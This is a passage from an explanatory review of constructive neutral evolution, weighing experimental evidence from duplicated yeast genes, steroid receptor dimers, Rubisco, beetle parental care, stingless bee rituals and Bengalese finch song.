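The second mutation is as likely to hit the copy that is already broken as the intact one. If two mutations that compensated for each other in separate copies could also do so within one copy, that copy would work alone again and the cell could lose the other. The team tested this by building 23 genes that each carried two such mutations, and none of them restored growth. Some of these doubly mutated copies could still form a working enzyme with a third mutant, so a spare copy can carry more than one disabling mutation and still form a dependency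 later.

### Whether the change could spread by drift

After the duplication, the first damaging mutation is likely to be harmless to the cell, because the other copy still makes a normal enzyme. When a second mutation damages that copy, the cell has to rely on the mixed enzyme. The neutral account therefore requires the mixed enzyme to work as well for the cell as the single gene's enzyme did before the duplication.

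Després and colleagues tested this with 34 of their pairs. Their cells have two sets of chromosomes, so they used cells with one working copy of the gene as the equivalent of the ancestor. Only 6 pairs grew at a rate that they couldn't distinguish from the ancestor's, so most pairs were not neutral under standard conditions. When they increased the cytosine in the medium by 50%, they couldn't distinguish 17 pairs from the ancestor.

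Even the pairs that passed may not be neutral in nature. Wild yeast populations are large, so differences too small to show up in a laboratory growth test can still matter. *The limits of subfunctionalization* therefore warns that yeast isn't an ideal organism in which to look for the process.

The strains' reliance on cytosine may have had the opposite effect. Ordinary yeast can make uracil from other materials, so a weaker Fcy1 might harm it less than it harmed the strains in the experiment, which would bring more pairs close to neutral. But if the cell hardly needs the enzyme, selection also does little to preserve the pair once both copies are necessary.

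The number 207 doesn't measure how often evolution would reach the working combinations, because the team put broken copies together and then selected for restored function. Després told a news site that the copies became dependent on each other in fewer than 1% of the combinations, which was more than the team had expected (Adrien, 2024, *Evolution of proteins*). In the rest, the second mutation would leave the cell with no working enzyme. Selection would remove those mutations, while further mutations continued to damage the spare copy. How often a pair becomes mutually dependent before losing a member depends on the rates of all these events, which the experiment didn't measure.

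The gene for Fcy1 has duplicated several times in yeasts, but the copies have not come to need each other in any known lineage. Because this happens easily in the laboratory, Chou and colleagues ask what limits it in nature, and suggest disadvantages that laboratory conditions might not reveal. Most of the pairs slow growth, which could be one limit, particularly in large populations. Chance could also explain the absence, since there are so few duplications to examine.

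Chou and colleagues call the stage at which both copies are broken "a point of no return", because a cell that then loses either gene has no working enzyme. However, a mutation that exactly reverses the damage in one copy would make that copy self-sufficient again. Such a mutation is rare, as the ratchet argument requires, but selection would favour it where the mixed enzyme slows growth, so we might expect only the nearly neutral pairs to last. Other changes can make a return harder with time. Proteins that stay bound together may accumulate surface changes that make separation harmful, as studies of steroid hormone receptors suggest.

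### How quickly a spare copy dies

Under the neutral account, the spare copy must survive until the second mutation arrives. Under Ohno's hypothesis, it must survive even longer, until a rare beneficial mutation arrives. Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*, tracked duplicated genes while mutations arrived quickly and the number of copies stayed at exactly two.

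The researchers put the gene for a protein that glows both green and blue into the bacterium *E. coli* on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome. Some populations had two working copies of the gene. Others had one working copy and one that the researchers had disabled beforehand, which kept the plasmids the same size. The two copies faced in opposite directions, because bacteria tend to delete or multiply repeated DNA that faces the same way. In each of five rounds, the researchers introduced about two amino acid changes per gene and then kept the cells that glowed as required. In the last three rounds, they kept only the top 0.01% of cells.

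Having two copies did protect cells from losing their glow at first. In the first round, mutations eliminated the glow in 73.7% of cells with a single working copy but in only 59% of those with two. If each copy fails independently with a probability of 0.74, both should fail in 0.74², or 55%, of cells, close to the measured 59%. The populations with two copies also accumulated more mutations per gene in the first two rounds and became more varied.

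The protection didn't last. One of the two copies was dead in 38% of cells after the first round and in 81% after the fourth. Among cells selected for green light, those with two copies glowed more brightly than those with one, but they improved no faster relative to their starting brightness. Some combinations of useful mutations did appear earlier with two copies. For example, one double mutant passed 1% of the population in the third round in cells with two copies and in the fourth round in cells with one. Mihajlovic and colleagues suggest that a second copy might help more when a new function needs several mutations, since single mutations were enough here to make the protein much greener.

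The experiment supports the claim that mutations usually destroy a spare gene before it gains a new use, but it doesn't test constructive neutral evolution. Drift had little effect because the populations had more than 10,000 members and selection was severe. The researchers also kept the brightest cells, which would tend to eliminate those with two dim copies, the kind of pair that survives in Stoltzfus's simulation. When they selected for green and blue together, they might have expected one copy to specialise in each colour, but they found no such division among the cells they examined with two active copies.

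The result does give some idea of how easily one copy can be lost outright when a protein's copies work independently. Stoltzfus assumed that only about a tenth of the substitutions that alter a protein reduce its activity by more than 10- to 100-fold. In the fluorescent protein, about two substitutions per gene eliminated the glow in roughly three-quarters of single copies, which suggests that each substitution did so at least half the time. The two measures differ, because a cell can stop glowing detectably after a somewhat smaller loss of activity. Still, a gene this fragile would undergo fewer of the partial losses on which the simulation depends.

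Fcy1 offers a way around this difficulty, because a copy that can't work alone can still be useful in a mixed enzyme. In the fluorescence experiment, a copy counted as dead if cells didn't glow when only that copy was switched on. Every broken Fcy1 copy would have failed that test. The number of pairs that survive by complementary loss may therefore depend heavily on whether the proteins bind to each other.

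### New functions after the dependency

If two copies come to need each other early, selection preserves both, so they have much longer to acquire new functions than Ohno's spare copy would. In *Subfunctionalization of duplicated genes as a transition state to neofunctionalization*, Rastogi and Liberles (2005) simulated a small population with duplicated genes for simple model proteins that could bind two different molecules. When the copies could divide the binding between them, this division played an important role, mostly as a step toward new functions. Protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, may include real examples. In some pairs of duplicated kinases, one copy has lost its catalytic activity and now regulates the other.

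Dividing the work may also be useful in itself. Extra copies of a gene can upset the balance between the amounts of different proteins in a cell, and *Subfunctionalization reduces the fitness cost of gene duplication in humans* argues that losing part of each copy's activity reduces this imbalance. If so, a mutation that makes two genes depend on each other could be slightly beneficial when it spreads. The neutral models assume that the original duplication did no harm. If it was harmful, selection may have helped to spread the losses that these models attribute to drift.

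## Steroid hormone receptors and the hydrophobic ratchet

A protein can come to need a partner even if its gene never duplicates, because many proteins pair with identical copies of themselves, as Fcy1 does. Such a pair is called a dimer, and a protein that works alone is a monomer. Probably more than 60% of proteins work in groups of two or more, and the great majority of these groups are dimers, according to the textbook chapter *Oligomerization* (2022). Many groups have no known function that depends on being in a group, although the usual explanation for why groups last is that they do something useful. In *A hydrophobic ratchet entrenches molecular complexes*, Hochberg, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested another explanation, in which the surfaces where the partners touch change until the partners can no longer separate safely.

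### What happens to a covered surface

Cells are mostly water, and the amino acids on a protein's surface are mainly ones that mix well with water. Water-repelling (hydrophobic) amino acids mostly sit inside, where they help hold the fold together. If a mutation puts one on the surface, the protein may misfold or clump with others, so purifying selection tends to remove the mutation.

When a protein starts to pair with copies of itself, the patch where the partners touch is shielded from water. Hydrophobic amino acids do little harm there, so mutations that add them can spread by drift. *Molecular time travel* (Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology, 2020) explains that a protein can freely lose a young interaction of this kind but not an old one. At first the patch still resembles the rest of the surface, but after enough hydrophobic changes, breaking the pair would expose a patch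 that a monomer can't tolerate. Purifying selection then preserves the pairing, whether or not it is useful.

The genetic code makes these changes tend towards hydrophobic amino acids. A gene specifies each amino acid with three DNA letters, called a codon. Each of the 16 codons with T in the middle specifies one of five strongly hydrophobic amino acids, and none of the 16 with C in the middle does. Any mutation from C to T in the middle of a codon therefore makes that site more hydrophobic, and mutations towards A and T are more common than the reverse in most organisms studied. Even without that mutational bias, 23 of the 61 codons that specify amino acids (38%) specify one of the eight that biochemists usually class as hydrophobic.

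Hochberg and colleagues estimated more carefully what share of amino acids would be hydrophobic if mutation alone determined it. They calculated this share from the genetic code for genomes with different proportions of G and C. They then ran simulations, 200 at a time, with mutation rates that other researchers had measured in mice, baker's yeast and two bacteria. The expected share was higher than monomers tolerate on their surfaces.

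A rough calculation shows how this could lock a pair together. Suppose a monomer can tolerate hydrophobic amino acids at no more than a fifth of the sites in a patch, but can tolerate any amino acid there once a partner covers the patch. In the long run, each covered site has a 38% chance of being hydrophobic. A patch of ten sites will then be within the monomer's limit about 20% of the time, a patch of 20 sites 7%, and a patch of 40 sites 1.2%. The limit of a fifth is made up, and real partners don't tolerate every amino acid where they touch. But the calculation suggests large interfaces should be much harder to give up than small ones, although no single change is irreversible.

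### The ancestral receptors

Steroid hormone receptors are proteins that switch genes on when a hormone such as oestrogen, testosterone or cortisol binds to them. One part of the receptor binds DNA and another binds the hormone. In oestrogen receptors, the hormone-binding parts of two receptors pair through a large interface. In the other class, which includes the receptors for testosterone and cortisol, the hormone-binding part is a monomer, and the protein's own tail folds over the patch that corresponds to the oestrogen receptors' interface.

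Both classes descend from a single receptor that existed more than 500 million years ago. Hochberg and colleagues, working in Joseph Thornton's laboratory at the University of Chicago, calculated the probable sequences of this receptor and of the later ancestor of the second class, then made both proteins. The hormone-binding part of the older protein formed dimers, but that of the younger one didn't.

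To find out whether pairing helped the older receptor, the researchers altered its interface so that it paired less readily. One alteration, L184E, replaced the hydrophobic amino acid leucine with glutamic acid, which is charged. They then measured how strongly each version switched on a gene in cells. According to UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity* (2020), the ancient protein worked no differently as a dimer than as a monomer. The test could detect a receptor that worked badly, because L126Q, a change elsewhere in the receptor, made it less able to switch on the gene but left pairing intact. The researchers also measured how the response varied with the amount of receptor gene in the cells, since too much receptor could hide a modest defect.

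Deleting the younger receptor's tail or weakening the tail's hold uncovered the patch. The exposed patches did not pair up again. Instead, the protein became less stable and tended to clump. This lineage therefore no longer needed a partner, but it still needed something to cover the patch it had inherited from its paired ancestor. Adding the tail to the older receptor did not stop it from pairing, so other changes must also have contributed to the switch.

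Because ancestral sequences are estimates and an error could change the result, the researchers also built versions with the second most likely amino acid at every uncertain site. As before, only the older receptor paired. The older receptor reconstructed from an alternative family tree, which requires two extra gene losses, paired more weakly.

These experiments give good evidence that pairing can persist without improving the receptor's known function. They don't show how pairing began, because the older receptor was already a dimer. Tests in cultured cells also can't rule out a benefit to the whole animal that is too small to measure but large enough for selection to act on.

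### Hundreds of protein families

Hochberg and colleagues then compared hundreds of dimers with related monomers. For each dimer, they also compared the share of hydrophobic amino acids in the interface with that on the exposed surface of the same protein. Most of the interfaces had become too hydrophobic to expose without harm.

An interface could also be hydrophobic because selection favoured useful partners that bind tightly. The survey therefore shows that breaking most dimers apart would now be harmful, but not how many dimers are useless. Hochberg thinks the ratchet also entrenches complexes with important functions, and that many other complexes never had a function or lost it long ago. The claim about complexes without a function extrapolates from one well-studied family and a few others.

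*Oligomerization* also reports that the proportions of proteins in groups of two, three, four and so on are much the same in bacteria as in vertebrates and land plants, though researchers' choice of which proteins to study may bias the figures. If most pairings had been slightly harmful when they arose, we would expect more of them in vertebrates, whose populations are far smaller than those of bacteria. The similarity fits the ratchet better, because strictly neutral changes accumulate at the same rate in populations of any size. It would also fit if pairing benefited all of these organisms.

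### Haemoglobin: a use that came later

Human haemoglobin has four subunits, two alpha and two beta. It binds oxygen cooperatively, so once one subunit has bound oxygen, the others bind it more readily. This lets haemoglobin take up oxygen in the lungs and release much of it in the tissues.

In 2020 Pillai and colleagues, also in Thornton's laboratory, rebuilt haemoglobin's ancestors. The earliest was a monomer, followed by a dimer of identical subunits that existed before a gene duplication produced the alpha and beta kinds. The dimer bound oxygen tightly but not cooperatively. After the duplication, two amino acid changes were enough to make the protein assemble in groups of four, bind oxygen less tightly and gain some cooperativity. *Quaternary Structure Transitions of Human Hemoglobin* explains that this was possible because the oxygen-binding site and the surface where subunits meet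 already affected each other.

The dimer lacked cooperativity, so the most obvious benefit of assembly can't explain why it first formed. But pairing could have helped in a way the researchers did not test, for example by making the protein more stable in the ancient animal's blood. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues call rebuilding ancestral proteins the "gold standard" for testing accounts of this kind, but it can show only what an ancient protein did, not how much that mattered to the animal.

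The second step is easier to judge because it greatly changed how the protein binds oxygen, and a change of that size in an oxygen carrier is unlikely to be effectively neutral. Haemoglobin later acquired further controls. Small molecules called organic phosphates make it hold oxygen less tightly, and *Origins of allostery in vertebrate hemoglobin evolution* (Cortez-Romero, Bautista and colleagues, 2026) used reconstructed ancestral proteins to trace how that response arose. An animal that lost the pairing today would lose abilities that did not exist when the pairing began.

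### Rubisco: a useful partner that became essential

Plants and many microbes use the enzyme Rubisco to capture carbon dioxide. Rubisco sometimes reacts with oxygen instead, and biologists call its preference for carbon dioxide its specificity. The most common type, form I, has eight large subunits, which catalyze the reaction, and eight small, noncatalytic ones. Every known form I Rubisco needs its small subunits to work, though other forms work without them.

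Schulz, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of increased complexity and specificity*, reconstructed Rubisco's ancestors from just before and just after the small subunit joined. The earlier ancestor couldn't bind the subunit, and the later one already depended on it (ESRF (2022), the European synchrotron where the team analysed the crystals, gives a short account). The subunit made Rubisco more specific and more efficient, so its arrival was probably not neutral. The atmosphere had no oxygen yet, however, so avoiding oxygen can't have been much of an advantage. Selection more likely favoured the subunit because it made Rubisco more efficient, and the specificity became valuable later.

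Dependence on the small subunit was a separate matter. A single historical change made the earlier Rubisco clump into insoluble fibres unless the small subunit was there to prevent it. As far as Schulz and colleagues could tell, the change did not improve the enzyme. When they reversed 14 changes in the later Rubisco, it became soluble on its own but still had no activity without the small subunit.

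Schulz, Zarzycki and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons in *Layered entrenchment maintains essentiality in the evolution of Form I Rubisco complexes*. They started with the earlier ancestor plus seven changes that let it bind the small subunit without needing it, then added other changes from the same period of its history.

| Changes added | Activity without the small subunit | Activity with it |
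|---|---|---|
| E271R | about 40% | unchanged |
| R269W, E271R and L273N | about 10% | almost fully restored |
| L192I | about 40% | 87% |
| L192I and G158C | about 16% | about 60% |

*Activity relative to the starting enzyme under the same conditions. The last row multiplies the separate losses that the researchers reported.*

The changes in the first two rows weaken the contacts between pairs of large subunits. Four of these pairs make up the full set of eight, and with weakened contacts the set falls apart unless small subunits bridge the pairs. When the researchers added a molecule that pushed the pairs back together, the enzyme worked again without the small subunit. The changes in the last two rows leave the set of eight intact but impair the chemistry. The small subunit makes up for part of this loss, probably by altering how the large subunits move, though Schulz and colleagues call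 this mechanism speculative.

The masking in the last two rows is incomplete. On these figures, L192I would reduce the enzyme's activity by 13% even with its partner present, which seems too much to be effectively neutral unless the cell had more Rubisco than it needed. But activity also depends on the concentration of the sugar that Rubisco acts on. With the small subunit bound, the double mutant's top speed was half the starting enzyme's (0.13 reactions per second against 0.26), but it reached half its own top speed at a much lower sugar concentration (161 micromolar against 402). By these figures, it would be the faster enzyme wherever the sugar was below roughly 80 micromolar. The same two changes could therefore have been harmful, neutral or beneficial, depending on conditions inside a cell that lived more than two billion years ago.

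The order of the changes is also unknown, and the effect of each one depended on it. When Schulz and colleagues reversed L192I and G158C in the soluble version of the later Rubisco, it regained only about a quarter of its activity without the small subunit, so other changes must also contribute to the dependence. The reversals also slightly lowered its activity with the small subunit, which suggests that changes that deepen a dependency can sometimes be useful once the partner is in place.

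Every known form I Rubisco still needs its small subunit, possibly because it depends on the subunit in several separate ways. A lineage that loses one of these dependencies by chance still has the others. One cyanobacterium's Rubisco is partly soluble without the small subunit but barely active, as we would expect if only its need for the subunit to stay soluble had weakened. Having several dependencies to lose at once is a different barrier from the hydrophobic ratchet, which depends on the supply of mutations at one interface.

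### Dependence on chaperones

Chaperones are proteins that help other proteins fold or assemble. A chaperone that helps many proteins provides spare capacity that each of them could come to rely on. *Protein Management* (2022), a chapter in the same textbook as *Oligomerization*, considers whether this is an evolutionary trap, in which a protein that has help gradually loses the ability to fold alone, and whether the help allows useful changes that would otherwise be impossible.

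Experiments with the bacterium *E. coli* suggest that both can happen. Its main chaperone of this kind, GroE, encloses proteins in a chamber while they fold. *In vivo client proteins of the chaperonin GroEL-GroES* describes experiments in which researchers evolved enzymes in cells that made extra GroE. GroE masked mutations that made the enzymes less stable. The enzymes improved, but they also became prone to clumping and dependent on GroE. The masking came before the damage, as the neutral account requires, but drift did not spread the changes, because the researchers were selecting for better enzymes. In ordinary *E. coli*, 42 of the 57 proteins that need GroE probably take part in metabolism. These natural cases don't show whether the mutations that made these proteins dependent were useful.

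Plant Rubisco is a more extreme case. In a 2024 talk, Hochberg described how it came to need at least six dedicated chaperones, although its distant ancestors needed none. Some additions transformed the enzyme's chemistry, while others seem to have been accidents that it could no longer lose. *Origin of chaperone dependence and assembly complexity in Rubisco’s biogenesis* retraced how Rubisco and its chaperones came to interact, and concluded that the dependence evolved neutrally and may be reversible without making Rubisco a worse enzyme. If so, this dependence is easier to reverse than the one on the small subunit, and plant breeders might be able to simplify Rubisco's assembly.

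### Complexes that changed back

Form II Rubiscos, found in some bacteria, lack a small subunit, and their large subunits form groups of two, four or six. In *Structural plasticity enables evolution and innovation of RuBisCO assemblies*, Liu, Pereira and colleagues (2022) compared many of these enzymes, reconstructed their ancestors, and found that the groupings had changed, and sometimes changed back, quite easily. The ratchet evidently does not lock every protein that forms groups. GEN's *Rubisco enzyme molecule* contrasts this with form I, whose set of eight became fixed, and attributes the difference to selection. Schulz and colleagues instead think that selection probably does not directly maintain form I's need for the small subunit. Grouping matters little to the activity of form II enzymes, so a lineage that changes its grouping may lose nothing, provided that the newly exposed surfaces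 are not too hydrophobic.

Some bacteria have also gone back from two proteins to one. Many relatives of *E. coli* have two small heat shock proteins, IbpA and IbpB, whose genes arose by duplication. IbpA binds tightly to damaged proteins that have clumped together, and IbpB helps it detach so that other chaperones can refold them. One family of bacteria, the Erwiniaceae, lost IbpB. Karaś, Kochanowicz and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution towards simplicity in bacterial small heat shock protein system*, reconstructed IbpA as it was before and after the loss. They found that two amino acid changes had made it bind damaged proteins less tightly, which allowed it to do both jobs as efficiently as the pair. The reconstruction places these changes and the loss of IbpB on the same branch of the family tree, so it can't show which came first. If the changes came first, they would have made IbpB dispensable,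 and drift could then have eliminated it. If the loss came first, the bacteria must have managed for a time with a less effective system.

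## Animal behaviour and language

Constructive neutral evolution need not be limited to molecules. Genes that shape behaviour also mutate, drift and undergo purifying selection. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit dispute the usual assumption among biologists who study behaviour that only natural selection can steadily make it more complex. In their account, the interacting parts can be the neurons, glands and muscles of one animal, or separate animals, such as a parent and its young. One animal's behaviour may happen to make up for a harmful mutation in another. If the mutation then drifts to fixation, the second animal can't do without that behaviour. They work through two cases, one in bees and one in beetles.

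### The egg-laying ritual of stingless bees

Workers of the stingless bee *Melipona quadrifasciata* build a cell, fill it with food and seal it once the queen has laid an egg inside. Before she lays, the workers bow to her and she taps them on the head. The workers tremble, push the front of their bodies into the cell and dash in and out as they discharge the food. One worker lays an egg, which the queen eats before laying her own.

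Workers in many species of stingless bee lower their heads before the queen, turn them slowly from side to side and then freeze. This is one of the simpler versions of a ritual that varies between species. In the genus *Plebeia*, which has about 30 species, the queen and workers of some species grasp each other with their forelegs, while in others they push each other, do both, or do neither. The ritual probably coordinates the queen's laying with the workers' building, or lets the queen assert dominance, but neither purpose seems to need so much detail. Queens that researchers placed among workers of another species often still managed to lay.

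Catherall-Ostler and Dixit start their model from a simpler ritual, since the closest relatives of stingless bees have much simpler reproductive behaviour. Perhaps a worker walked up to the queen when a cell was ready and tapped her rapidly with its antennae, and the queen stopped everything else and became strongly motivated to lay. A mutation might then make workers dart at the queen and retreat after tapping her. Darting is usually aggressive and could start a fight, but the queen is already intent on laying and ignores it, so the mutation does no harm and can spread by drift. Later mutations could add contact with the front legs, open jaws or a shaking head in the same way. The model doesn't depend on darting having come first.

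The masking is plausible, but it is less clear what the colony comes to need. The tapping was essential from the start, because it summons the queen. The darting is an added part of the ritual, but it doesn't count by Stoltzfus's test, because losing it wouldn't lower fitness. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit count the link between the darting and the queen's motivation as a new dependency, since the darting would do harm without that motivation, but this dependency would end if the darting did. The queens that laid among foreign workers suggest that the ritual's details are superfluous, and so that little has come to depend on them.

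Catherall-Ostler and Dixit say that the ritual is subject to a ratchet because it can return to its earlier state only if the mutation for darting reverses, whereas many mutations could elaborate it. This asymmetry exists for a trypanosome gene that has lost a T, because only one exact insertion restores it. But many different mutations might spoil an elaborate movement. If a movement is easier to lose than to gain, then by the same counting argument, rituals should get simpler. The bees would fit the theory better if queens in some species no longer responded to tapping unless workers also darted, which researchers could test by preventing workers from darting.

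Movements also take time and energy, whereas a protein that sticks to its neighbour by accident uses hardly any. If darting took up five seconds of each worker's ten-hour day and the colony's output fell in proportion, the selection coefficient would be about −0.00014. That would be effectively neutral in a population with an effective size of a few hundred, but not in one of 10,000, where the limit is well below 0.0001. These figures are invented, but they show how small the disadvantage of a useless habit has to be for the habit to be effectively neutral.

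Catherall-Ostler and Dixit raise this objection themselves and concede that truly neutral variants may be rarer in behaviour than in molecules. They reply that the added movements could be short and take little effort. They also argue that behaviour offers far more chances for masking, because the effect of a gene in one individual often depends on the genes of others. It is also unclear whether one mutation could produce a whole new behaviour, but single genes sometimes make a large difference, and the process could also work through many mutations with small effects.

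### Beetle larvae and their parents

Burying beetles breed on the bodies of small animals such as mice and songbirds. The parents strip off the fur or feathers, roll the flesh into a ball and bury it. In many species they then feed the larvae regurgitated carrion. *From facultative to obligatory parental care* reports that species vary greatly in how much their larvae need this. Without care after hatching, whole broods die in some species, while in others survival falls only slightly. Survival can even rise, because parents often kill some of their young.

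In the model, selection first favours parents that stay to guard their brood. As the parents feed on the carcass, they leave behind oral fluid containing digestive enzymes, which happens to make the flesh easier for larvae to eat. A mutation then weakens the larvae's jaws. The fluid makes up for the weakness, so the mutation is effectively neutral and drifts to fixation. From then on the larvae need a fluid that was once incidental, and further losses can accumulate.

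This model avoids the main difficulty with the bees, because it starts with a loss in the larvae and ends with something they need. Larvae of *Nicrophorus orbicollis* generally die without their parents' oral fluid even when researchers give them liquefied carrion, so weak jaws can't explain the deaths. Larvae of other species can digest carrion on their own, and the ancestor of *N. orbicollis* probably could too. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit suggest that this species has lost an enzyme or a microbe that it needs for digestion.

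Experiments on the common burying beetle, *N. vespilloides*, are relevant to several steps of the model. Its larvae can survive without care after hatching. Rebecca Kilner's group at the University of Cambridge set up four laboratory populations from wild beetles. In two of them, parents stayed with their larvae in every generation, and in the other two, the researchers removed the parents before the eggs hatched.

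Jarrett, Evans and colleagues (2018), in *A sustained change in the supply of parental care causes adaptive evolution*, found that larvae from the populations with care had smaller jaws for their body size than larvae from those without. When the researchers put broods of ten on a carcass with no parents and no opening bitten into the flesh, fewer larvae from the populations with care survived. Care had therefore made the larvae less self-sufficient, as the model predicts.

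Jarrett and colleagues interpret the change as adaptation, in which one partner evolves to do less when the other does more. If large jaws take a lot of resources to grow, selection would favour smaller ones as soon as parents helped. Their survival test compared larvae only without parental care, so it shows that larvae from populations without care had kept or gained something useful in those conditions. It doesn't show whether smaller jaws helped larvae whose parents fed them or just did them no harm.

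These populations changed quickly, which is a reason to suspect selection. After 13 generations, parents in the populations without care were about twice as likely as parents in the others to bite an opening in the carcass before the researchers removed them. *Evolutionary change in the construction of the nursery environment* also reports changes after 13 generations and attributes them to selection on variation already present. The researchers had deliberately increased that variation by mixing beetles from different woods.

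### Hidden mutations

In *Parental care results in a greater mutation load*, Pascoal, Shimadzu and colleagues (2023) tested whether care allows harmful mutations to persist. After 20 generations, they took beetles from all four populations and mated brothers with sisters for up to eight more generations. Inbreeding exposes harmful mutations that have no effect when an animal inherits only one copy. Half of the inbred families received care after hatching.

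All the inbred families eventually died out. Among families that received no parental care, those descended from the populations with care reached 50% extinction one generation earlier than the others. Among families that received care, ancestry made no difference. Pascoal and colleagues conclude that care had let harmful mutations persist and had hidden their effects, which they think could explain why animals seldom lose parental care once they have evolved it. They quote the geneticist James Crow, who wrote in 1966 about improvements in human living conditions that "there is no turning back", because the accumulated mutations would take full effect at once.

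DNA evidence supports the first part of this. Mashoodh, Trowsdale and colleagues (2023), in *Parental care shapes the evolution of molecular genetic variation*, sequenced the beetles' genomes after 30 generations and found that care maintained genetic variation, while populations without care quickly lost much of theirs. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit say that changes in population size don't explain the loss, and they take it as a sign that the beetles had come to depend on care, as their hypothesis predicts.

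But a population can lose a variant only if some of its members lack it. A mutation that has become fixed leaves no healthy version for selection to favour, so the whole population would fail without care, as *N. orbicollis* does. The lost variation is evidence of masking, an early step, and it also shows that *N. vespilloides* could still return to living without care. Populations without care survived for dozens of generations and lost some of the harmful variants. Among families that were not inbred, a history of care made no difference to breeding success, even when the researchers withheld care. *The evolutionary demise of a social interaction* also reports that beetles kept without care lost traits that parents use to provide it and larvae use to solicit it, so the arrangement is not yet locked in.

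Other behaviours could hide the effects of mutations in a similar way. Animals that huddle for warmth need less fat or fur of their own, and theory predicts that weaker selection on insulation will eventually leave each animal unable to keep warm alone. Parents, nests and shelter protect animals from some effects of harmful mutations, so opportunities for masking are probably common. That doesn't show how often masking leads to fixed dependencies.

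### Genomes and signals

If complex social behaviour arose neutrally, genomes should show signs of relaxed rather than positive selection. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit cite a 2023 doctoral thesis on treehoppers, a group of small plant-feeding insects. Maternal care evolved several times in this group, accompanied by pronounced relaxed selection. Across insects ranging from solitary species to those with large colonies, selection also tends to be more relaxed in species with more complex societies.

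Pascoal and colleagues give two other reasons to expect this pattern in social animals. Only a few members of a cooperative group usually breed, which reduces the effective population size and strengthens drift across the whole genome. Selection also acts more weakly on genes whose benefits go to relatives than on genes that benefit their bearer. Relaxed selection could therefore be a consequence of social life even if positive selection produced every part of that social life. Still, smaller effective populations would help behaviours that slightly reduce fitness to spread.

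Catherall-Ostler and Dixit also draw on comparisons of animal signals. In *Is sociality required for the evolution of communicative complexity?*, Ord and Garcia-Porta (2012) compared models of how signals evolved in ants, frogs, lizards and birds. Some models linked a signal to social life, habitat or body size. In the neutral model, differences between species reflected only how long ago their lineages had separated.

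| Group | Comparisons | Neutral model first | Second | Third | Factors that Ord and Garcia-Porta implicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | habitat |
| Birds | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | habitat and body size |
| Lizards | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | social life |
| Ants | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | some sign of adaptation, but no clear cause |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 4 | 2 | |

Each comparison included between four and seven models. If the rankings had been random, the neutral model would have come first about 2.5 times, so coming first seven times is a good result. But it doesn't exclude selection, and Ord and Garcia-Porta themselves implicated ecological or social factors in three of the four groups. A neutral model may also rank first because researchers did not think to test the factor that mattered.

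Even a perfect fit to the neutral model would not show a ratchet. The model describes a trait that changes at random, so that close relatives resemble each other and distant ones differ, and it lets signals become simpler as easily as more complex. Constructive neutral evolution predicts a trend towards complexity and a growing need for the added parts. Researchers could look for the trend by testing whether a model with an upward bias fits better than one without. Several of the measurements, such as the duration of a call or a lizard's display, don't count parts, and none shows that the animal would suffer if it lost a part.

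Catherall-Ostler and Dixit also predict that differences in complexity should track the strength of drift. The prediction holds only where masking is imperfect or the behaviour slightly reduces fitness, because population size doesn't affect the rate of strictly neutral change. The neutral model in these comparisons uses ancestry rather than population size, so it doesn't test the prediction directly.

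They list six more studies, of lemurs, warblers, wrens, swallows and two sets of frogs, in which adaptive explanations mostly failed and the differences appeared to follow drift. But they included only studies with that result, so the list shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. In contrast, *Coevolution of social and communicative complexity in lemurs* cites support for the idea that social life drives complex signals, in animals from insects to primates. For example, primates that live in larger groups have larger vocal repertoires. Freiler and Smith (2025), in *Sociality does not predict signal complexity in response to playback*, found no such link in a family of electric fishes. This result counts against one adaptive explanation but does not support the neutral one.

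### The song of the Bengalese finch

The biological anthropologist Terrence Deacon has argued that relaxed selection helped to produce human language. His main example is the Bengalese finch, a cage bird descended from the white-rumped munia, which Japanese breeders began to domesticate about 250 years ago. According to *Self domestication and the evolution of language*, they bred it for its white plumage, not its song. Yet its song has become more complex and variable than the munia's, and depends more on what the young bird hears. Bengalese chicks can learn munia songs, but munia chicks can't learn the more complex Bengalese songs.

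Deacon set out this explanation in the National Humanities Center's *Rethinking the natural selection of human language* (2010). A wild munia needs the right song to find a mate, defend a territory and be recognised by its own species. In captivity, the song no longer served these purposes, so selection stopped removing mutations that weakened the bird's inborn song pattern. As the brain's main motor centre for song lost its strict control, other brain systems, including those for hearing, attention and learning, could influence what the bird sang.

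Kirby and Ritchie simulated this idea in *Selection, domestication, and the emergence of learned communication systems*. Each of 100 virtual birds inherited a table of how readily each of eight notes should follow another, which acted as a filter on the songs it heard. A young bird heard 50 songs, picked five that its filter accepted and worked out a grammar from them. For the first 500 generations all the birds heard a single song type, their fitness depended on recognising their own species and being recognised by it, and strong filters evolved. For the next 500 generations a tenth of the songs were random, but the filters kept these out. Kirby and Ritchie then simulated domestication by switching off the effect of song on fitness for another 500 generations.

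Mutations weakened the filters, which let random songs through and made the birds' repertoires more varied. A song's predictability can be measured by dividing its number of different notes by its number of different note-to-note transitions. Lower values mean less predictable songs. In the simulation, this ratio fell from about 0.95 to 0.6. It is about 0.8 in real munias and 0.4 in real Bengalese finches.

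Kirby and Ritchie admit that this measure would give a random song the best score for complexity. They therefore also looked at the size of the grammars, which grew, and tentatively concluded that song had become more complex. The simulation shows the direction of change better than its speed because its mutation rate was high. Each of a bird's 81 genes had a 5% chance of mutating in each generation, which gives about four mutations per bird.

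The biologist Kazuo Okanoya, who discovered the difference between the two birds, offers a rival explanation. Females of both kinds prefer complex songs. He proposes that predators and other hardships in the wild kept the munia's song simple, and that domestication removed them, allowing female choice to favour complexity. Kirby and Ritchie reply that the preference may have been there all along without driving the change, but their model leaves it out. Domestication can also add pressures. *To Tame a Songbird* notes that weaker selection from the natural environment often comes with stronger selection from living close to other animals and people. Comparing captive munias that choose their mates with others whose mates the breeder assigns would help to distinguish the two explanations.

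Deacon's account of the finch also differs from constructive neutral evolution because selection no longer acts on the song itself. Mutations can then accumulate, but no purifying selection is left to turn the new arrangement into a dependency. When CYT-18 masks a defect in an intron, by contrast, the cell still needs the intron removed, and selection still acts against any failure. For language to fit the theory, learning must have taken over a function that was still needed.

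### Language and relaxed selection

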